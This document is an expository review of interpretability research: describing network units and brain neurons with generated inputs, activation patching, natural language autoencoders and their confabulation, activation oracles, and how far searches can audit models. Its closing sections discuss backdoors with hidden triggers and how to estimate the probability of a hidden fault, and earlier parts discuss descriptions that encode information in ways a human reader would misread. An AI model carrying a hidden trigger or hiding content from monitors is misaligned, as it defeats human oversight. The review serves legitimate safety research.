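Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, automated the step from words to pictures. Their program gives a unit's description to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on a control set of photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the proportion of pairs in which the generated picture gives the higher activation. The other, the MAD, is

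(mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

For example, suppose three control photographs give activations of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures give 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The generated pictures have a mean activation of 3.25, and the controls have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the MAD is 1.25.

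Correct descriptions of output units in the classifier ResNet18, whose categories are known, had an average AUC of 0.98, and random descriptions averaged 0.47. Kopf and colleagues then scored three programs that describe units inside networks. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, while the other two averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN often wrote abstract descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator can't easily draw, so a low score may be partly due to the generator.

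Both of these scores failed at least one of the tests for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The control photographs show random things, so few of them nearly match the description. A high score is good evidence that the description names something that activates the unit, but the description could still be too narrow or too broad.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model revise the description of a unit after seeing how strongly the unit responded to each set of generated pictures. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but the program later found "weightlifting", which gave a higher activation. For about a quarter of the units across the networks tested, the best description was one the language model had proposed that wasn't on the starting list. The program chooses descriptions because they produce high activations,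 so those activations can't also serve as an independent test.

Changing the image generator helps show how much the result depends on the pictures. When Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with a different generator from CoSy's, their CoSy scores fell, but their scores on a test with ordinary photographs stayed about the same. They also intervened more directly by using an image editor to remove only the named object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added visible flaws, so a surprising result could come from the editing rather than a wrong description.

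### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied this approach to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, 438 of them in V1 and 205 in V4. They did not show the new pictures to the monkeys. Instead, they used a "digital twin", a network that predicts each neuron's response to any image because researchers have trained it on recordings from that neuron. The work had three stages:

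1. In the translation stage, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for images. To check that the captions kept enough visual detail, an image generator drew new pictures from them, and these resembled the originals much more than they resembled unrelated images.
2. In the hypothesis stage, the digital twin predicted each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs. Gemini read the captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and wrote a short description of what excites the neuron. For neurons active enough at rest for a decrease to be informative, it also described what suppresses them, using the 15 photographs with the lowest responses.
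3. In the verification stage, Gemini turned each description into 15 varied prompts, and the generator Imagen 4.0 drew a picture from each. The digital twin then predicted the neuron's response to these pictures.

The descriptions often failed to specify the right position, size or angle. Lad and colleagues therefore rotated, shifted and resized each picture and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. They did the same with random photographs to check whether these adjustments alone could produce the result. They counted a neuron as a success if its best picture passed the threshold.

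| Area | Threshold, compared with natural images | Success with pictures from the description | Success with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large gap between the last two columns is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about individual neurons. The gap also holds at a stricter threshold. In V4, 84.4% of neurons passed the 99th percentile with pictures from the description, and none did with random photographs.

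The result for suppression in V1 may be weaker because many different kinds of image suppress the same neuron, so a single description would miss most of them. Another possible cause is that V1 neurons are also sensitive to exact angles and the spacing of stripes, which are hard to specify in words and hard for an image generator to draw. Lad and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

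The test is also easier to pass than the percentages suggest. Of the 1.2 million photographs, 5%, or about 60,000, are above the 95th percentile. A description could lead to a picture in this range and still miss much of what distinguishes the neuron's strongest responses. The comparison was with random photographs rather than near misses, so it doesn't show that every feature in a description matters.

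More importantly, the responses are predictions. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the digital twin predicted reasonably well, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin were all probably trained on similar photographs, so they may share a sensitivity to features that affect the real neurons less. That shared sensitivity can't fully explain the result, because random photographs score much lower on the same twin. But only new recordings could show that the descriptions hold for the monkeys' neurons, especially with unusual images.

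### Testing a description with new recordings

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, did make new recordings, from people's brains rather than single neurons. Three people had already listened to 20 hours of stories in a brain scanner. The researchers trained a model to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and found the short phrases with the highest predicted response for each voxel. A language model summarized these phrases as a description such as "food preparation" and wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's description.

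The same three people then returned to the scanner for the new stories. Of 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraphs than to the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The descriptions therefore captured something that affects the brain's responses but accounted for only part of the possible effect.

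Antonello and colleagues also used near misses to separate three brain regions that all respond to places. With the original descriptions, each region responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers then looked for descriptions that would activate one region but not the others. For example, they wrote stories with location names but no directions, although the two usually occur together in ordinary speech.

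This worked for two of the regions. Location names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and descriptions of unappetizing food selectively activated the parahippocampal place area. Text matching the third region's description, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three regions, so that description does not explain what sets the third region apart.

A successful test can fall far short of a full explanation, as the result for unappetizing food shows. The test identifies a feature that distinguishes one region from two others, but that feature would be a strange summary of a region known for responding to places. Antonello and colleagues accept that other features might activate the same region or voxel just as well.

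### Whether controlling a neuron means understanding it

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo matched neurons in V4 to units in an image network, then used the network to design images to control those neurons. According to MIT News, these images made the neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images did. They also tried to excite one neuron without exciting its neighbours, and for most of the neurons they tested, they succeeded with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

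In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz describe a similar experiment on mouse V1. On the first day, their team recorded neurons' responses to thousands of photographs. Overnight, the team trained a network to predict these responses and generated the image that should excite each chosen neuron most. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same mice.

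In one mouse, 131 of 150 V1 neurons responded more strongly to their generated image than to the best Gabor pattern, a blurred patch of parallel stripes that many neuroscientists had regarded as the ideal image for a V1 neuron. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them. The generated images often contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Of the 150 neurons, 114 also responded more strongly to their generated image than to the best matching patch from 5,000 new photographs, and the difference was significant for 52.

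These experiments renewed an argument about whether control amounts to understanding. The best case that it does begins with the difficulty of the test. The network had to predict responses to images unlike those it learned from, and exciting one neuron without its neighbours required it to capture differences between them. The results in mice also contradicted a common belief about what V1 neurons respond to most, so the researchers surely learned something about the visual system.

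But the network used for control is itself hard to understand. Antonello and colleagues point out that such models are not scientific theories that describe the world in ordinary language, and Lad and colleagues argue that finding images that drive a neuron doesn't reveal which features it encodes. Researchers who use one opaque network to control another may be able to predict the result without knowing why it occurs.

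The experiments give this objection some support. DiCarlo's group found very effective synthetic images using a model that was only about 54% accurate at predicting responses to such images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. Walker and Sinz also used each generated image as a template, predicting a stronger response the more closely a photograph matched it. These templates predicted the neurons' responses less well than templates from a simple linear model, although the generated images excited most neurons more than the linear ones did. This fits what Geirhos and colleagues proved about the extremes of artificial units.

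DiCarlo's reply that such models are useful either way doesn't settle the question. Control is strong evidence that a model has captured part of how the neurons respond. It becomes evidence of understanding when a person can use the result to state what matters and correctly predict what happens when it changes. The mouse experiment did this for one general claim about Gabor patterns, but it produced no comparable claim about what each neuron does.

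### Replacing activations inside a network

All these tests change an input and measure the response of one unit, neuron or region, so they don't test the claim about mechanism. In an artificial network, researchers can investigate the mechanism with activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activations from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes.

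Huang and colleagues used this method to check their account of the small letter-counting model. The matching inputs had suggested that an attention head in the first layer collects the count and a head in the second layer copies it to the position where the model answers. The researchers changed one letter in the string to change the correct count, then copied the heads' outputs from the run on the changed string into the run on the original.

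Replacing the first head's output produced the whole change in the model's preference between the two counts, and then replacing the second head's output as well added almost nothing. In the reverse order, replacing the second head's output produced the whole change and replacing the first's added nothing. This result is expected if the count goes from the first head to the second and has no other route to the answer.

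Their model for adding three-digit numbers gives a fuller example. It has two layers with four heads each. Given text such as "362+451=", it writes the answer one digit at a time, from left to right, and it answered 98.01% of the test sums correctly. The first digit of 362 + 451 depends on the hundreds digits, 3 and 4, and on whether the tens digits, 6 and 5, add up to at least ten. They add up to 11, which carries 1, so the first digit is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8.

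Huang and colleagues first used a trained generator to sample preimages, sums that gave nearly the same activations, and then read them. They looked at the outputs of the first layer's heads at the equals sign, just before the model writes its first digit. For one head, every matching sum had 6 and 8 as its hundreds digits, in either order, while the other digits varied. For another head, the tens digits were always 1 and 6, or close to those values.

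They then proposed what information each component contains. Three heads in the first layer contain the hundreds digits. Each may contain only one of the two digits, but together they always contain both. The fourth head contains the tens digits. When the model combines the four outputs, it keeps the hundreds digits, but the tens digits matter only for whether they produce a carry. The second layer mostly passes this information on.

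This proposal can be tested by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs from a run on a second sum. Suppose the second sum is 162 + 251, which has different hundreds digits from the original but the same tens digits. Copying the outputs of the first three heads from this run should move the model's first digit from 8 towards 4, and copying the fourth head's output should make no difference. If the second sum is instead 312 + 421, the hundreds digits are the same as in the original but the tens digits no longer produce a carry, so copying the fourth head's output should move the first digit from 8 towards 7.

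The results supported the proposal. When Huang and colleagues replaced outputs with those from sums with different hundreds digits, the three heads mattered but the fourth did not. The fourth head mattered when the tens digits differed. They also replaced the outputs one after another in both directions, as in the counting model. Replacing one second-layer head had an effect before the first-layer heads were replaced but not after, so its information about the hundreds digits must have come from those heads.

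The matching inputs show that a head's output contains the hundreds digits, but a later layer might ignore that output completely. Replacement showed that the model uses the digits to choose its answer, and it showed which later heads depend on them. Replacement alone would not have identified the information so precisely. If changing both hundreds digits changes the answer, a head that contributes to the change might contain one digit, both digits or only their sum, and the matching inputs distinguish between these possibilities.

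The proposed mechanism also explained the model's mistakes. In 347 + 256, the tens digits add up to only 9, but a carry from the ones digits raises the total to 10, so the first digit of the answer should be 6. The model doesn't consistently bring the carry to the place where it chooses the first digit, so it may write 5 instead. Huang and colleagues found that this failure accounted for all of the model's mistakes. A carry from the ones digits can affect the hundreds only when the tens digits add up to 9, which may be why the model records only the sum of the digits in that case and not in others.

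This account can predict where the model will fail, so it is much closer to the mechanism claim than any generated input alone. But the replacements tested which heads carry information to the answer, not how the model turns the digits and the carry into a sum. Replacing only one of the three heads also leaves the model with hundreds digits from two different sums. This combination may never occur in ordinary use, so the effect is harder to interpret than that of replacing all three.

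The addition model is also tiny, with internal states of only 32 numbers at each position. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and colleagues read the outputs of 26 heads that earlier researchers had studied by other methods, and their interpretations differed from the earlier ones for only three. They also obtained readable results from selected heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but didn't attempt a full account of how it works. Reading the matching inputs for many components takes considerable human effort, so researchers usually have to narrow down the components first.

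## Judging a description by whether the state can be rebuilt from it

Training a language model to describe internal states in ordinary English is a faster approach than reading matching inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced such a system at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a short text.

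Nobody has a known correct description of a state to compare against, so Anthropic counts a description as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the state accurately.

### One model writes and another rebuilds

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a state into text. Its prompt asks for a description and includes the state in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an estimate of the state. Each NLA covers a single layer, often about two thirds of the way through the model, and describes the state at one token position at a time.

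If h is the state, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to minimize the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many states and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average state h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

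Suppose there are only two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor estimates (1, 0) as (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1) as (0.28, 0.96), the squared error is 0.08 for each state, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. Perfect estimates would give an FVE of 1.

Each round of training has four steps:

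1. The program runs the model on ordinary text and records a batch of states.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state.
3. The reconstructor estimates the state from each description, and the description scores better the smaller the error.
4. The program adjusts the verbalizer to make high-scoring descriptions more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

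Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in these steps requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, and ask it what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each snippet. They then train the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries, which usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

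Claude wrote those summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about what the internal states contain. This makes the warm start a kind of prior.

### What changes when the text never enters the model

A generated image produces the chosen state when the network under study processes it, but an NLA's description has to go through a reconstructor. Suppose the state comes from the middle of a story about a spaniel, and the description is "informal story about a family pet". Feeding that description to the original model would produce a different state. The reconstructor can recover the right one only because it was trained to turn descriptions into states.

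A high FVE therefore doesn't support even the production claim that this input can cause this state. The check is also less independent than the one Huang and colleagues used. They ran each sampled text through the model under study, which was fixed, whereas an NLA's reconstructor changes during training to suit the verbalizer's descriptions. The original version of analysis by synthesis had a firmer basis, because its rules for generating speech came from acoustics.

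As with a picture, someone finds a description that reproduces a state and concludes that the description's content is the state's content. The viewer of a picture has to supply an interpretation, but a description already contains one, and it is easy to forget that this interpretation needs separate evidence.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Some answers were facts about the user that the conversation implied, such as an occupation. Scores rose along with the FVE during training, although some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The results show that the descriptions carry information, but researchers may not need an NLA to get it, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well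 on all five tasks.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found similar results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a separate language model the descriptions but not the original text. The model correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as topic and tense, and picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

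Lek and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions convey more than the general topic. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" They trained NLAs for three open models and compared each text's description with the description of a similar text that had a different answer. After the warm start, the text's own description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other description did. After a few hundred rounds of training, the ratio was about three to eleven times.

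The verbalizer might also hide information in its exact wording that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and these reductions didn't grow during training. Summarizing a description in two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but a summary also leaves out content. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

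They also deleted individual claims about the original text. Removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one did. Removing a false claim increased the error more if the claim was related to the text. Both patterns held on average but were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak test of whether a particular claim is true.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

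The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a state from each version of the description and calculated the difference Δ between the two rebuilt states. They then changed the model's actual state h at the line break:

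h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the original state. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

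The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it may have just made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a hint in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and altering the state to match, made odd numbers more common than a random change to the state did, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

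Both experiments show that words in a description can correspond to changes in a state that affect what the model does, but they don't establish what the state is. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state in the second experiment helps cause the model's choice. They point out that it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers, and that the same edit could have the same effect in each case.

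### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate, which means that their descriptions contain specific claims that are false. One text about Korean history led to a description that named a particular historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, although the text didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check the claims that the NLA for Opus 4.6 made about ordinary texts. The texts supported the following shares of the claims:

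| Kind of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Themes, such as "Korean dynastic history" | 64% |
| Entities, such as a named king | 28% |
| Details, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims had some connection to the text. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more.

The open models did worse. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims from Anthropic's four released NLAs. This standard is strict because it also counts claims that the text leaves open. When they trained their own NLAs for three models, they combined the rate of such claims and the number of writing errors into a single index. The index rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90), so better reconstruction went with less reliable descriptions.

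One of their examples shows how a description can be both informative and false. The original text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included three names, all wrong.

### Starting from false descriptions

If an NLA needs true descriptions to rebuild states, an NLA that begins with false ones should either learn to write true ones or reconstruct badly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a replication that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used Anthropic's released code but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. When warm-started on ordinary summaries from Claude, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with the 0.75 Anthropic obtained with the larger dataset. They then changed only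 the warm-start summaries.

In the mildest version, the researchers added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. It disappeared completely in fewer than 100 rounds of training on the reconstruction error, about 12% of the total. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since a sentence that never varies uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell one state from another.

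They next asked Claude to express a love of Carthage within the summaries themselves. One summary compared the pattern of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. These references were harder to remove, but only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection.

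These two runs are encouraging because they suggest that training on the reconstruction error can remove an opinion that came from Claude and has nothing to do with the states. But it removed the opinion because the opinion didn't help with reconstruction, so it may not remove a false claim that does.

For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to each text but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, which are Latin American textile pictures. Claude's summary said they originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, and almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

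At first, a reconstructor trained on the false summaries reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. Training both models on the reconstruction error then removed nearly all of the difference. The researchers also gave each NLA 1,000 new texts. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and judge, leniently, how far each was true of the text. They called the true claims plausible, because a claim can fit the text without correctly describing the model's processing.

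| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt states almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training made the false-start NLA slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful.

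### What the reconstructor may be using

One possible reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models usually write three paragraphs, and the last is about the token the state comes from. In earlier tests, removing this last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly mattered. Claude's false summaries usually quoted the final word correctly, so even the false-start NLA learned to provide this information. An NLA trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds, compared with about 780 in the full runs.

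The false claims may carry information too. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about craft workshops and another about cookery, the reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which subject. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it, and it also reached an FVE of 0.67. Its quotes had roughly the right tone or subject, but it invented their content. At least three very different styles of writing can therefore lead to nearly the same score.

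The replication is limited because it covered one small, fairly old model, used a fifth of the usual documents, and had a language model judge the claims. Even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The small dataset probably isn't the main reason, because Lek and colleagues' figures imply that the text supported only 7.4% of the claims from Anthropic's own release for Qwen2.5-7B. Model size may matter more, since the text supported about 24% of claims for the two largest open models they tested. Nobody has repeated the false-start experiment on a model as capable as Opus 4.6, so we don't know whether a false start would last there.

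The comparison with Opus 4.6 also weakens the case for using the FVE to rank NLAs. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the replication (about 0.61 versus 0.70), yet its claims were true far more often.

### Information is not truth

To rebuild a state, the reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes that state from others. A false sentence can do this as well as a true one if the verbalizer uses it consistently. Suppose an NLA accurately describes texts about dogs and texts about tax law. We could alter the verbalizer to write "tax law" in place of "dogs" and vice versa, and alter the reconstructor to swap the words back before it processes the description. Every estimate would stay the same, but every description of these texts would mislead a human reader.

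Denamganaï proves this in general. Let σ be any reversible way of replacing each possible text with another. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor first undoes the replacement, the new estimate is

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

This equals the old estimate, so the FVE can't change. No score that depends only on how well the pair rebuilds states can guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.

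The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrases rule out some of them, but a false sentence is still false after it is translated into French, so a code that swapped whole meanings could pass this test.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for private codes in very small models. The input texts came from templates, so every fact in them was known. All five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Flipping this wording noticeably changed the original reconstructor's estimate 53% to 89% of the time, but did so for a separately trained reconstructor only 8% to 23% of the time. True claims still affected the separately trained reconstructor's estimate, so the false wording was largely a convention between the two models that were trained together.

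For full-sized models, the evidence is mixed. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two released NLAs, one for Qwen and one for Gemma. Qwen's descriptions worked no worse with Gemma's reconstructor than with Qwen's own, but Gemma's descriptions worked somewhat better with Gemma's own. Private codes are probably not the main reason these descriptions are unreliable.

A simpler reason is that reconstruction hardly depends on most individual claims. Dingeto tested 1,517 claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA by replacing them, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements clearly changed the estimate. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test often missed a topic that the state was known to contain. Still, the estimate seems to depend much more on the gist of a description than on its specific facts, since paraphrasing the whole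 description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction.

Training on the reconstruction error can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that reads "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining states is zero, just as it was before. For any estimate u of length 1, the expected squared error is

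2 − 2(average state · u) = 2

with or without the description. Lek and colleagues therefore trained a different kind of reconstructor, which receives a noisy copy of the state and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly up and to the right, "horizontal" helps by ruling out "up". The new method reduced unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, another open model. The descriptions stayed about as informative, so a better training objective seems to help, but most claims still lacked support.

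Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from characterizing it by giving it a role, which explains why the problem is worst for claims about the model's processing. In their example, a description links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and characterizes it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The words identify the state, and they may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. If we replaced the role with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, the score would depend only on how far the new wording moved the reconstructed state.

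They apply the same reasoning to the deletion experiment. If the reconstructor responded to whether a claim is true, all false claims should matter equally little. But related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. The experiment also covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence that the method favours true claims about what the model is doing.

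### Reading for themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They advise reading descriptions for themes rather than literally, and giving more weight to a claim that appears at several token positions. When they compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of a text, repeated claims were more likely to be true. They treat the results as hypotheses and check them by other means, as in the rhyme experiment. They also argue that an unprompted description, such as the NLA's mention of rabbits, is better evidence than an answer to a leading question.

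This is a good reply to anyone who would discard the method altogether. Denamganaï's experiments support the part about themes. In one test, programs had to use an NLA's description to identify which of several conversations it came from. They scored 58% to 74% for Qwen, where 0 means the evidence was uninformative and 100% means a perfect ranking.

In a harder test, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also included eight false ones, each differing from it in one or two claims. The model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's description, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were therefore good enough to identify a subject, but rarely to distinguish a true account from a close alternative.

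The advice also has gaps. About a third of the claims about themes were false even for Opus 4.6. Neighbouring tokens often have similar states, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a claim may recur because the verbalizer repeats the same mistake. Most importantly, the researchers tested both rules on claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it, so it is unknown whether the rules work for claims about the model's processing.

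Denamganaï tested one such claim, that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, by running the model again without the hint. A simple weighted sum of the activations could detect whether the hint had made the difference, so the state contained that information. Yet the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. An NLA can therefore miss something important about a state as well as invent things about it, so an omission from its description is not evidence that the state lacks the information.

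Šekrst and Geld suggest that researchers report identifying claims separately from characterizing claims, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. To test a characterizing claim, a researcher could edit it and rebuild the state. If the rebuilt state doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's state, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

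### Training on known answers

Another approach trains the describing model on questions with known answers. Anthropic calls such a model an activation oracle. It receives a state and a question, such as what language a text is in, and training directly penalizes a wrong answer. The questions may concern a hidden instruction, a category the text belongs to, or the words near the state. By contrast, an NLA's training never compares its description with a correct one after the warm start.

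This advantage applies only to questions with known answers. Researchers usually don't have answers to the questions they most want to ask, so they have to hope that an oracle's accuracy carries over to those questions. *Activation Oracles* gives some reason for this hope. Its oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in further training, even though the facts weren't in the input text and the oracles had never trained on states from such a model. In one test, an oracle read the states of a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it.

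Oracles also confabulate. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently invented details when pressed. Some apparent successes may have come from reconstructing and paraphrasing nearby words, or from the oracle's general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data reduced vague and invented answers only modestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about ten percentage points. In Denamganaï's test with close false accounts, a language model that read an oracle's answer scored 19%, so direct training on known answers didn't solve the problem there either.

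In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in Llama-3.1-8B, or removed words from its input, and recorded how its output changed. They then trained language models to predict these changes and to describe what activates a given direction. Training on the changes requires a model's explanations to agree with the outcomes of interventions, which is much closer to the interventionist standard than requiring them to rebuild a state.

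When describing directions that were not in its training data, a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar direction in the training data. A larger Llama model did no better than the trained copy, so having the same internal organization as the model under study seems to help. But the reference descriptions came from an automated method that can be wrong, and a trained explainer may learn its mistakes. Researchers can at least check a prediction about an intervention by carrying out the intervention.

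## Deciding which alignment questions this evidence can settle

A generated input can settle the alignment question of whether a model can do something bad. If a search finds a prompt that makes a model write insecure code, anyone can run the prompt and read the code. But a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model will never write insecure code, because such a prompt may still exist.

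A search covers very little of the input space. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 10²² possible strings of five tokens. A program that tested a billion of these every second would take about a million years to finish. Searches that follow gradients are far more efficient than guessing, but they get little guidance when a string has no effect until it is nearly complete.

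### When a failed search is informative

A failed search is informative if we know what it covered. For a very small model, researchers can sometimes try every possible input. For a larger one, they can take a random sample of the inputs it receives in ordinary use. If a behaviour occurs at a rate r, the probability of missing it in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. So if 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no bad behaviour, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 cases per million conversations. The result doesn't apply to conversations unlike those in the sample, such as ones that take place after a certain date.

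Researchers can also measure how often a search fails by training bad behaviour into some models on purpose and counting how many of these planted cases the search finds. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden fault, and let d be the share of planted faults that the search finds. If it never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a failed search is

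p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a model has a fault is 10% before a search. If the search method finds 88% of planted faults, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 1.3%. If the method finds half of them, the probability falls only to 5.3%, and if it finds none, the probability stays at 10%. The calculation assumes that the real fault would be about as easy to find as the planted ones, which is hard to check when nobody knows what the real fault is.

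### Does the model have a hidden trigger?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally. Generating inputs is a natural way to reconstruct the trigger, since the auditor wants an input that produces a certain result.

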